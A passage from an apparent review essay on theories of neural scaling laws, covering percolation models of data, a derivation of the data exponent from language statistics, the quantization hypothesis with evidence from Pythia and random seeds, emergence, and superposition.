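The main objection is that the kernel stays fixed in this limit. The network only learns how to combine features it had at the start, whereas a language model develops representations of grammar and meaning during training. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, whose theory appears below, conclude that kernel theories with fixed features offer "limited guidance" for such models. Bahri and colleagues' own experiments support the objection, since trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones.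 A researcher could compute a new kernel from the trained network, but the theory would then not explain how training produced that kernel.

One result from this work needs no assumption about eigenvalues. If the training set stays fixed while the network's width m grows far beyond the number of examples, the difference between the loss and its infinite-width value shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this with several datasets and architectures. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls any power law with an exponent of 1 "trivial", in contrast to exponents that depend on the details of the data and model. Like the averaging of independent errors across neurons, this effect gives a width exponent of 1 without superposition. It is unlikely to explain the exponent in language models, because the experiments used only about a hundred training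 examples and no language model is wider than its number of training tokens.

### One model of data that gives clusters or a manifold

The manifold theory treats a task as one smooth function, and the quantization model treats it as a long list of separate ones. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derives both from a single description of data. Brill represents all possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer for both. A sonnet and a Python program call for different functions, so they would not be linked. Brill assumes that the format of the input is unrelated to the structure of the task, and therefore treats each link as present at random with probability p.

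Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, describes the clusters that form. Below a critical value of p, every cluster is finite. Above it, one giant cluster spans the whole grid and, as p increases, soon contains most of the linked points. At the critical value, cluster sizes follow a power law. Brill identifies the separate clusters with quanta and the giant cluster with the single manifold of Sharma and Kaplan.

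In this model, a network does not learn a quantum in one step. Each cluster is a surface in its own right, with an intrinsic dimension of 4 if the grid has at least six dimensions, and the network approximates the function on it gradually. An ideal learner gives its first parameters to the largest cluster. It moves on to the next when a parameter spent there would reduce the loss by more. Two cases follow:

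- If individual clusters are easy to fit, the loss depends on how many of them the network has reached. The exponents are then those of the quantization model.
- If clusters are hard to fit, the loss depends on how well the network has fitted the largest ones, and both exponents are 4/d, with d the dimension of a cluster.

The probability p is a free parameter, and nothing in the model pushes it towards the critical value. Brill argues that people select for data near that value when they choose what to train on. Data with p far below it are nearly random and can only be memorized, while data with p far above it depend on too many dimensions at once to be learned efficiently. This is plausible, but nobody has measured p for a body of text.

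For high-dimensional data, Brill calculates that α = 1, which gives a data exponent of 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.28 for the Chinchilla runs, and the later refit that Brill cites gives 0.37 ± 0.02. Brill takes the gap to mean that language models could still learn more efficiently from data, but it could equally mean that Brill's model is wrong. The predicted parameter exponent depends on how a network's capacity grows with its size. It is 1 if capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and 0.39 if capacity is proportional to width.

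The value α = 1 also depends on a questionable step. At the threshold, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to $s^{-5/2}$. Brill ranks clusters by the probability that a randomly chosen point lies in a cluster of size s or larger. This probability is proportional to $s^{-1/2}$, which makes the size of the kth cluster proportional to $k^{-2}$, but it counts each cluster once for every point in it. The number of clusters of size s or larger is proportional to $s^{-3/2}$, and ranking by that number gives sizes proportional to $k^{-2/3}$. This decline would be too slow for the quantization model, which requires frequencies that fall faster than 1/k.

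Brill's simulations agreed well with his predicted curves, but they can't resolve the question because he grew each cluster from a random starting point, which favours large clusters in the same way. He also tested a form of nearest-neighbour regression rather than a neural network, and supplied it with a full map of every cluster. These problems cast more doubt on the numbers than on the idea that one kind of data can produce either picture.

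### Predicting the data exponent from text

None of the theories so far predicts the exponent of a language model from the text it learns from. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for the data exponent, using two statistics. (In what follows, n is a number of tokens.)

The first is how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the researchers compared how often the two occur $n$ positions apart with how often they would by chance. The differences form a matrix whose largest singular value measures the strongest association at that distance. This value falls approximately as $n^{-\beta}$.

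The second is the rate at which context reduces uncertainty. The conditional entropy $H_n$ is the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the previous $n$ tokens. It falls toward a limit $H_\infty$ as $n$ grows, and the gap $H_n - H_\infty$ is roughly proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$.

The exponent then follows in three steps:

1. A frequency estimated from D tokens has a random error proportional to $D^{-1/2}$. A model can detect associations at distance n only if they are stronger than this noise, so $n^{-\beta}$ has to exceed $D^{-1/2}$. The longest usable context is therefore $n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$.
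2. A model that makes perfect use of n\* tokens has a loss of $H_{n^*}$, which is above $H_\infty$ by an amount proportional to $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$.
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives

$$L(D) - H_\infty \;\propto\; D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

In this account, more data helps mainly because it lets the model use context from further back. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so doubling the usable context takes $2^{1.76}$, or 3.4, times as much text and reduces the loss above the floor by 20%.

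The derivation assumes that a model learns to use the context within its reach faster than that reach grows. Otherwise, the slower process would set the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this assumption on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens. The loss at each context length approached its limit faster than the predicted overall rate, as required.

They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of TinyStories and of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fitted exponents to the learning curves, starting with the five smallest datasets and adding larger ones. The measured values below are 95% intervals.

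| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Decay of conditional entropy, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, widest range | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is good, particularly since the researchers did not adjust anything to fit the learning curves. On TinyStories, the measured exponent drifts downwards as the fit includes larger datasets. Some drift is not surprising, because the researchers expect the prediction to fail once the usable context approaches the longest context the model can process.

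A more detailed test used a separate learning curve for each number $n$ of preceding tokens used in prediction. If the theory is right, these curves should coincide when the amount of data is divided by $n^{2\beta}$ and the loss is multiplied by $n^{\gamma}$. They nearly did, and for most models the match became visibly worse when $\beta$ was moved outside its error range. The exception was a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with $\beta$ at about 0.65, well below the measured value.

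The prediction depends partly on trained networks. Long contexts almost never repeat exactly, so the researchers could not estimate $H_n$ by counting. Instead, they estimated γ from the losses of the models with the most training data, using only three points for WikiText. But the curves were consistent across GPT-2-style transformers, LLaMA-style transformers and Mamba models, which are not transformers. This suggests that γ is a property of the text.

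The loss floor is a bigger problem for comparisons with other work. Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted both γ and the learning curves without subtracting the floor, $H_\infty$. The predicted and measured exponents are then consistent with each other, but neither is directly comparable with the exponents of 0.28 to 0.37 reported for Chinchilla, where the fits include a floor. The missing floor could also explain some of the gap between this theory and Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/3.

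The theory covers only scaling that is limited by data, so its formula gives no exponent for parameters, width, depth or training steps, and it is not an alternative to superposition as an explanation of the width law. For each dataset, the researchers checked whether a larger model would do better, up to 600 million parameters on WikiText, to make sure that model size was not limiting performance. The usable contexts in the experiments were only a few tens of tokens long. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism operates in models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

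β and γ also do not fix the exponent for every network. The researchers expect kernel methods and shallow networks to do much worse than the formula predicts, because they learn too slowly within the context they can use. On artificial data generated by nested rules, convolutional networks did better than the same reasoning predicts, because they could apply what they learned at one position in the sequence to every other position. Nobody has found an architecture with a similar advantage on real text, but one might have a larger data exponent than any current language model.

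## Whether language models learn skills in discrete steps

Multitask sparse parity could not test whether skills are discrete, because its subtasks were all-or-nothing by design. The first test on ordinary text, in the 2023 paper that proposed the quantization model, had mixed results.

### Loss on individual tokens

Michaud and colleagues tested seven of the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI had trained on about 300 billion tokens. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embedding tables. They ran each model on about 10 million tokens of test text and recorded the loss on every token. For the six smallest models, the mean loss fell as a power of the parameter count with an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found. The largest model did not fit the trend, so they left it out.

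In the simplest version of the theory, a token has one loss before the network learns the relevant quantum and a lower one afterwards. A histogram of token losses should then have two peaks, and tokens should move from the higher to the lower peak as models grow. The actual histograms had only the lower peak. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. Most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between 0.1% and 3%.

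This is not a serious problem for the theory by itself, because the loss before learning could differ from token to token. The curves for individual tokens are harder to explain. The largest model is about 340 times the size of the smallest, and at an exponent of 0.083 that much growth cuts the loss by 38%. If every token depended on one quantum and the loss floor were zero, the loss should drop sharply somewhere in this range on about 38% of the tokens the smallest model had not learned, and stay flat on the rest. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens whose loss dropped at a particular model size, but on most tokens the loss improved at several sizes.

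They replied that most tokens are polygenic, meaning that several quanta contribute to the prediction. To predict the next word of a news story, for example, a network might need to know some grammar, the subject of the story and the style of the newspaper. If it learns these at different scales, the loss on that word falls in several steps, and with enough quanta the steps merge into a smooth curve.

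This reply is plausible, but it weakens the theory in two ways. The derivation of the power law assumed that every prediction was monogenic, so the power law needs a new justification if most tokens are polygenic. The reply also makes the theory much harder to test, because an abrupt curve now counts as monogenic and a gradual one as polygenic. Michaud has worried that the reply is a patch. In the original paper, Michaud and colleagues conceded that it might be simpler to describe scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most predictions depend on many hidden discrete steps.

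### Grouping tokens by their gradients

If quanta exist, it should be possible to find some. Michaud and colleagues tried to do this by looking for predictions that a network makes in the same way. Their method, quanta discovery from gradients, has four steps:

1. They picked 10,000 test tokens that the smallest model, pythia-70m, predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, or a probability above 90%. A model that predicts a token badly may not have the relevant skill at all, and they expected well-predicted tokens to be monogenic more often. They left out many tokens that the model could get right by copying an earlier passage, because these were very common and did not cluster well.
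2. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers that describes how a small change in each weight would change the loss on that token. They used only the weights inside the model's layers.
3. They compared every pair of gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. They grouped the tokens by spectral clustering, a standard method that treats the similarities as links of different strengths and separates the tokens where the links are weak.

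If two predictions rely on the same circuit, changing the weights in that circuit should affect both, while predictions that rely on different circuits should have gradients with little in common.

Many of the 400 clusters made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a sequence of numbers, so the cluster could not simply reflect a shared output. Another contained line breaks in text that wraps at a fixed length, which the model can only predict by tracking the line's length. Most clusters consisted of a single repeated token, but usually in contexts with one clear reason to predict it. The method gave similar results on a small model trained on children's stories, where the clusters included "time" after "Once upon a" and the comma after phrases such as "One day".

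These clusters are good evidence that a model handles similar predictions in similar ways. They are weaker evidence for quanta, because spectral clustering divides the data into as many groups as the researcher chooses, and would do so even if the skills had no sharp boundaries between them. The method also assigns each token to a single cluster, which assumes that the token is monogenic. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic".

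Michaud and colleagues also used the clusters to test the power-law hypothesis. If the parameter exponent is 0.083, the frequency with which a skill is used should fall with its rank $k$ as $k^{-1.083}$, and cluster sizes might fall at the same rate. For clusters ranked between 100 and 1,000, the sizes fell roughly as $k^{-1.24}$. They put the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2 or more, so they considered the result compatible with the theory.

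There are several reasons not to put much weight on it:

- When they applied the method to multitask sparse parity, where they had set the exponent to 1.4 themselves, it gave about 1.1. That error is twice as large as the gap between 1.24 and 1.083.
- The slope depends on the number of clusters, which nothing in the theory determines. They dealt with this by drawing the curves for many different numbers of clusters and measuring the slope of their outer edge.
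- Since most clusters contain one repeated token, their sizes may partly reflect how common the tokens are, and token frequencies fall roughly as 1/k anyway.
- The expected value is itself uncertain. The exponent of 0.083 appears to come from a fit without a loss floor, whereas α in the theory describes only the loss above the floor. If α were 0.34, the parameter exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues measured with a floor, frequencies should fall as $k^{-1.34}$, which is slightly closer to the measured 1.24.

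The measurement fits an α of 0.083 and an α of 0.34 equally well, so it is only weak evidence for the theory. Michaud and colleagues called the agreement very rough and hoped that better clustering methods would make it more precise.

### Abrupt curves and random seeds

Even the abrupt token curves may be due to chance. Each curve had at most seven points, one for each model size, and each point came from a single training run. The result of a run depends on its random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the data. Among 10 million tokens, some will show a sharp drop between two models by chance, and a researcher looking for sharp drops will find them. Michaud and colleagues raised this possibility themselves.

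Michaud later checked some of the apparent jumps between the models with 160 and 410 million parameters against runs with other seeds, and many became less abrupt. This suggests that much of the abruptness in the original curves was noise. But averaging over seeds can also hide real jumps, so the skills may still be learned abruptly. Suppose that learning a quantum cuts the loss on a token from 4 nats to zero, and that two of ten runs learn it at the smaller size and seven of ten at the larger. The average loss falls from 3.2 to 1.2 nats, a moderate improvement, even though the loss in each run is always either 4 nats or zero.

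Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in small transformers. They trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs either handled the longer numbers well or mostly failed, with few in between. As networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size, although the proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A researcher with a single run per size could see a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the seed.

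One change was abrupt. Networks with fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads never succeeded, but some runs did very well once networks reached those thresholds. Zhao and colleagues interpret the thresholds as the minimum capacity that the skill requires. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so the scale at which an ability usually appears can be a poor guide to the smallest scale at which a network could have it.

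The closest evidence for language models comes from Pythia itself. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by the numbers from 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned this, but some smaller models never did. The ability appeared at very different times across seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000 steps of training.

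The researchers then looked for the cause in the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier position. They took the patterns of 16 attention heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, without changing any weights. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model could evidently do almost everything the task required except attend to the right positions. The result supports the idea that some skills depend on a small, identifiable part of the network, although here that part was a group of heads rather than a single one.

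The sudden jump is less conclusive, because Baherwani and colleagues plotted probability, whereas the quantization model is about loss. If the probability of the right token rises from 0.01% to 1%, the loss falls by 4.6 nats, but the change is barely visible on a plot that runs from zero to one. A line that looks flat at the bottom of such a plot can therefore hide a lot of progress. Their tasks were also simple and involved copying and pattern completion, abilities that earlier work had linked to sudden changes in attention. They think their findings support the quantization model, but we can't tell from them what share of a language model's loss comes from skills of this kind.

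Their artificial tasks raise a more basic problem for the idea that quanta are fixed units that exist in the data before training. In one task, a small transformer had to apply a simple rule to each cell of a row, using only the cell and its two neighbours. With short rows the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows it stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, although the rule was the same. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right cells, the long plateau disappeared. In this task at least, the abruptness came from the difficulty of finding the relevant cells among many others. Discreteness may therefore depend as much on context length and network type as on the skill.

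### Emergence as an effect of the metric

The dispute over sudden abilities began before the experiments with seeds. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the reported jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and a wrong answer a probability of 41%. If the test counts only the most likely answer, the model gets no credit. A small improvement that reverses the two probabilities raises the score from zero to one.

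Long answers have a similar effect. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability $p^{10}$. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95, the probability of a correct answer rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. Someone who saw only these percentages might think the model had suddenly acquired an ability, even though its loss per token fell steadily, from 0.22 to 0.11 to 0.05 nats.

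If the sudden appearance of abilities is mostly an artefact, there is less for discrete skills to explain, which removes part of the motivation for the quantization model. The argument does not refute the model, though, because the model predicts loss, which is already a continuous measure.

Michaud answers by pointing to multiple-choice tasks, where he thinks some sudden improvements are real. The best controlled evidence on this point comes from Zhao and colleagues, who used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. Training large models from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they took two small Qwen2.5 models, randomized the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture.

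When 5% of the training data were MMLU questions, most runs of the model with half a billion parameters scored close to zero. Above 20%, all of them scored at least about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or higher. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the right answer instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). For some mixtures, the runs formed separate groups in loss but not in accuracy. The distribution of loss on the general training text, however, had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds.

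This is fairly strong evidence that some jumps are not artefacts of scoring. It also fits the theory's account of why average loss is smooth, since each run could have a different set of skills but a similar total. But the skill that separated the two groups was modest. Runs in the lower group did not answer in the required format, and many in the upper group did so but scored little better than chance. The models had also learned a great deal before the experiment began, so the experiment concerns how a network relearns a skill, not how it first acquires one.

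After these results, it is hard to defend either the general form of the mirage argument or the view that an ability becomes available at one particular scale. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer's team itself found that 8% of the datasets with the most pronounced breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still looked emergent under better metrics. That is a small minority, whereas the quantization model requires discrete skills to account for nearly all of the loss.

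### Progress beneath a flat loss

The metric argument is that a score can jump while a model improves steadily. The loss can also hide steady improvement, as Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 with single parity tasks. In these tasks, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops. But a measure of how closely the network's weights resembled a solution improved throughout training, including while the loss was flat. This suggests that the network was not searching blindly until it happened to find the relevant bits.

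Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for hidden progress in the network's internal representations. They trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as binary addition and finding the shortest path in a graph. On six of the tasks, the best loss at each level of compute improved little or not at all over a wide range of compute, then fell quickly.

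Because the algorithms were known, Naidu and colleagues could check the network for intermediate results, such as whether there is a carry into each position when adding two binary numbers. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read these quantities from the network's hidden state, and compared them with probes on an untrained network. For addition, multiplication and two other tasks, the probes could read some of the quantities well before the loss dropped. They call these quiet features, and call features that appear during the drop loud features.

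A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so they also removed features from the hidden state. In a network that had mastered 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the network depended on the carry. The experiment doesn't quite prove that the early version of the feature caused the later drop in loss. Many quiet features also became harder to read again at the highest levels of compute, possibly because the network had switched to a different representation.

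The quantization model can accommodate hidden progress as an account of loss, because a token's loss can still have one value before a transition and another after it. The solvable model of Nam and colleagues already works like this. These results are harder to reconcile with the quantization model as an account of what happens inside a network. Its quanta are supposed to be indivisible, but a network can evidently learn parts of addition separately and well before the full skill. One could call the carry a quantum too, but learning it would lower the loss by almost nothing, so the theory's ranking of quanta by immediate usefulness would not explain why the network learned it so early.

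### Splitting the loss into smaller parts

If most predictions are polygenic, the loss on a single token is still an average over several skills, so researchers need a way to separate them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss both by groups of examples and by directions in which the weights move. A training step changes all the weights at once, but this movement can be written as a sum of movements along separate directions. Each of these changes the loss by approximately the slope in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature.

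Their method first finds the directions in which the loss surface curves most at successive checkpoints. It then calculates how much each direction contributed to the change in loss on each example. Finally, it groups examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. An example can belong to several groups, one for each direction, so the method doesn't have to assume that each example depends on a single skill.

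Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a model that adds three-digit numbers. When they clustered examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups corresponded to the position of the digit in the answer. When they used the separate directions, they also found groups that corresponded to carrying. A digit that involves a carry requires both skills, and the ordinary loss curve had mixed the two. They also report interpretable groups in a model trained on English text.

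The method is better suited to finding skills than to showing that they are discrete. It defines the start of a breakthrough as the point where the change in loss accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. To establish that skills are discrete, the researchers would also have to show that the curves for individual directions are steeper than expected if learning were smooth.

If a prediction depends on a few quanta, the theory implies that its loss should fall in steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) tests this on a variant of the parity task. Each of 32 tasks combines its own parity with one that all the tasks share. The answer is 0 if both parities are 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only the task's own parity can answer with certainty when that parity is 0, which is half the time. In the other half it can do no better than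 chance, which gives a loss of 1 bit, so its average loss should be 0.5 bits. One task's loss paused almost exactly at 0.5 bits, then dropped to near zero once the network learned the shared parity. This is a more demanding test than the ones on Pythia because the theory predicted the height of the step as well as its existence.

The same work changes the order hypothesis by making a skill's learning time proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. The difficulty depends on what the network already knows, so the network can learn a rare skill before a common one if it has just learned most of what the rare skill requires. This change answers an objection that Michaud and colleagues had raised against their own model, which treats quanta as independent even though skills probably build on one another. The change also gives the theory more freedom, because nobody can measure the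 difficulty of an unknown skill in advance.

The order can also change with the data. When the composite tasks were only slightly more common than the simpler tasks they were built on, the network learned the simpler ones first. When the composite tasks were five times as common, it learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently without using the simpler ones. Two networks that perform the same tasks can therefore have learned different quanta, so a list of quanta would apply only to a particular network trained on particular data.

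Another experiment used a transformer that writes out numbers in English, turning 346 into "three hundred forty six". The researchers extracted 13 candidate units from its checkpoints. Their method required each unit to be either in use or not in use for a given prediction, but did not require the network to learn a unit suddenly. Even so, three units appeared almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and the others appeared at distinct times between about 250 and 1,500 training steps. A new network built around these units had 36% of the transformer's parameters and predicted the same most likely next word 85% of the time.

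This goes further than gradient clustering because the units can be run as a model and compared with the original. But naming numbers takes only a short set of rules, and the transformer learned it from 300 examples. The experiments did not include natural language or large models, and it is unclear whether another run of the same network would produce the same units.

### The weak quanta hypothesis

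The evidence supports a weaker version of the quanta hypothesis than the original. The strong version says that everything a network learns is discrete and that the frequencies of these skills produce the scaling law. A weak version would say only that much of what a network learns consists of separate pieces, some of which it acquires suddenly. Copying, answer formats and simple arithmetic all support the weak version. It is still useful, because it gives interpretability researchers a reason to expect that they can take networks apart piece by piece. But it doesn't imply a scaling exponent, because if half of the loss came from skills that improve gradually, those skills could determine the shape of the curve.

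Even the strong hypothesis is difficult to refute. Michaud has admitted that he knows of no clean experiment that would falsify it. A defender can explain a gradual curve by adding more quanta, an unexpected learning order by differences in difficulty, and an odd distribution of cluster sizes by flaws in the clustering method. Each explanation may be correct, but if all of them are allowed, the theory rules out few results.

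The most promising test is to train many models of each size that differ only in their seeds. Michaud and colleagues suggested this for tokens that look monogenic, to find out whether the average loss across seeds falls smoothly or whether there is a real barrier to gradual progress. The later work on seeds shows that the average can fall smoothly even when every run either has the skill or lacks it, so the distribution of losses is more informative. If a token depends on one quantum, the runs at a given size should fall into two groups, with larger models having more runs in the lower-loss group, whereas gradual learning should produce a single group that shifts as models grow.

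The ten Pythia runs at each of several sizes would be enough for a first attempt, but ten losses can rarely distinguish two groups from one broad one. Zhao and colleagues used 80 seeds or more, which is practical only for small models. The researchers would also have to choose the tokens before looking at the results. Otherwise they could call any token with a single group of losses polygenic, and the experiment would have the same problem as the token curves from 2023. They could select tokens that share a gradient cluster in one set of runs and measure their losses in another. If most of those tokens had a single group of losses at every size, it would be hard to argue that discrete skills account for the scaling law.

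## Whether the data or the network sets the exponents

The theories disagree about whether changing the training data would change the exponents. In the quantization model and the theories built on data statistics, different data should give different exponents. Liu and Gore expect only the coefficients to change. Three studies from 2026 are directly relevant because the researchers chose or measured the statistics of their data.

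### Random walks and simplified text

Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and a random walk repeatedly moves from one node to a neighbouring one. Each node is a token. The next node depends only on the current one, so the network only has to learn a table of transition probabilities.

In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every pair of nodes has the same chance of being connected. All nodes then have about the same number of neighbours, so a walk visits them about equally often, and correlations along the walk fade exponentially. The resulting data therefore contain no power law. In a Barabási–Albert graph, new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many neighbours, so the frequencies of both nodes and transitions follow power laws.

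The researchers also simplified language step by step. They generated the simplest text from a bigram model, which uses only counts of how often each token follows another in web text. For the intermediate datasets, they used text written by transformers with one or two layers. For each dataset, they fitted the loss as a power of N at fixed D and as a power of D at fixed N, including a floor in every fit. The table gives the average exponents.

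| Training data | Power law in the data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi graph, 1,000 nodes | No | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Erdős–Rényi graph, 8,000 nodes | No | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Erdős–Rényi graph, 50,000 nodes | No | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Barabási–Albert graph, 8,000 nodes | Yes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Bigrams from web text | Yes | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | Not reported | 0.55 | 0.47 |
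| Text from a two-layer transformer | Not reported | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | Yes | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In every case, a power law fitted the loss better than an exponential curve. On the 8,000-node graph without power laws, the mean squared error of the exponential fit was 7 times that of the power-law fit for parameters and 24 times for data. A power law in the loss therefore doesn't require one in the data.

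For the data exponent, part of the reason is simple. Suppose a learner estimates the probabilities of V possible tokens by counting. The estimate of a probability p from D observations has a variance of p(1 − p)/D. To a good approximation, this adds the variance divided by 2p to the cross-entropy, or (1 − p)/(2D). Summed over all tokens, the excess loss is

$$\frac{V-1}{2D}$$

which is a power law with exponent 1 whatever the probabilities are. Applied to every node of the 8,000-node graph, the same argument gives an excess of about 49,000/D, or 0.005 nats after 10 million tokens. In Hutter's model, equally common features give an exponential curve because a single example is enough to learn a feature completely. A probability is never completely learned in this sense, since each further observation makes the estimate a little more precise.

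Counting doesn't explain the transformers' exponents. On the 8,000-node graph, the data exponent was 0.75, so the network learned more slowly than a counting table would. In Hutter's model, an exponent well below 1 indicates a heavy tail of rare features, but this graph has no such tail. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop in the network's internal activations even when the data have none, but they did not measure this.

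The results also count against the view that exponents hardly depend on the data, since the parameter exponent ranged from 0.67 to 2.44 among the three graphs without power laws. Liu and Gore could reply that their theory only covers data with sharp predictions. A node in the 8,000-node graph has about 13 equally likely successors, so predictions there are never sharp.

The contrast between bigrams and web text is harder to dismiss, at least for width. Both experiments used the same two-layer architecture and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the models differed in size only through their width. From a width of 128 to a width of 4,096, N grows by a factor of about 89, or roughly as $m^{1.3}$, because the embedding table dominates the narrow models. Multiplying the parameter exponents by 1.3 gives width exponents of about 1.3 for bigrams and 0.65 for web text. Superposition predicts about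 1 for both. The conversion is rough, and shallow models may behave differently from the larger ones for which Liu and colleagues fitted 0.91. Even so, a twofold difference between datasets is large for an exponent that superposition predicts should be the same for both.

The parameter exponent also changed when the text stayed the same. Most of these experiments used maximal update parameterization, a rule for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. With standard settings, the exponent on web text was 0.35 instead of 0.50 for two-layer networks, and 0.39 instead of 0.51 for four-layer networks. The two-layer runs also differed in context length and batch size, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. If further experiments confirm it, the data alone can't determine the parameter exponent.

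Barkeshli and colleagues warn that their fitted exponents changed with the range of the fit, and that their results on random graphs depended on a careful search over learning rates. They also think the power law in N might disappear entirely if each model size were trained with the best possible optimizer, because small models often fail to learn things that they could in principle express.

### Superposition and the speed of learning

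*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest controlled comparison for training time. Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore, who worked on the paper, also proposed the fixed exponents. The task has 1,024 features, and feature k is active with a probability proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A fixed teacher multiplies feature k by $k^{-b}$, so b determines how quickly the importance of features declines with rank. A student has to reproduce the teacher's output.

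Without superposition, the student has 1,024 dimensions and learns each feature separately. The remaining error on feature k decays exponentially at a rate proportional to its frequency. After time t, the student has therefore learned the features up to a rank of about $t^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. Each feature beyond that rank still contributes its frequency times the square of its importance, $k^{-(\alpha+1+2b)}$, and summing this tail gives

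$$L \;\propto\; t^{-(\alpha+2b)/(\alpha+1)}$$

When all features are equally important (b = 0), the formula reduces to α/(α+1), which Michaud and colleagues derived for training steps. The measured exponents closely matched the general formula across a range of α and b.

To create superposition, the researchers used a fixed random projection to compress the features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions. The student now learned a square matrix in this smaller space, followed by the reverse projection, a bias and a ReLU. In the middle of training, its loss fell roughly as 1/t for every α and b they tried. With α = 0.1 and b = 0, the exponent rose from a predicted 0.09 to about 1. Chen and colleagues call this roughly tenfold increase in the exponent a tenfold acceleration. The narrow student had a lower loss for part of the training, but its loss then levelled off at a floor set by its width.

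According to Chen and colleagues, random projection mixes frequent and rare features in every dimension. The wide student learns features one after another, and had learned about 400 after 1,000 units of training time, while the narrow student makes progress on all features at once. This mixing explains why the exponent no longer depends on the data, but not why it has the value it does. In a linear version of the model, mixing makes the student learn all features at the same rate, so the loss would fall exponentially. The 1/t law appears only with the ReLU and the bias, and Chen and colleagues say its origin is still unclear.

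The wide student also had no ReLU or bias, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. A wide student with both would have been a useful control. The choice of random projections mattered less. When the researchers also trained the student's embeddings, the exponents were 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 at the three widths.

Liu and Gore need an exponent that doesn't depend on the data, but their value for training time is 1/3, and language models come close to it. The process that slows language models' training isn't the one in this toy model, which uses squared error and has no softmax. The experiment is better evidence that superposition *can* make an exponent independent of the data than that it does so in language models.

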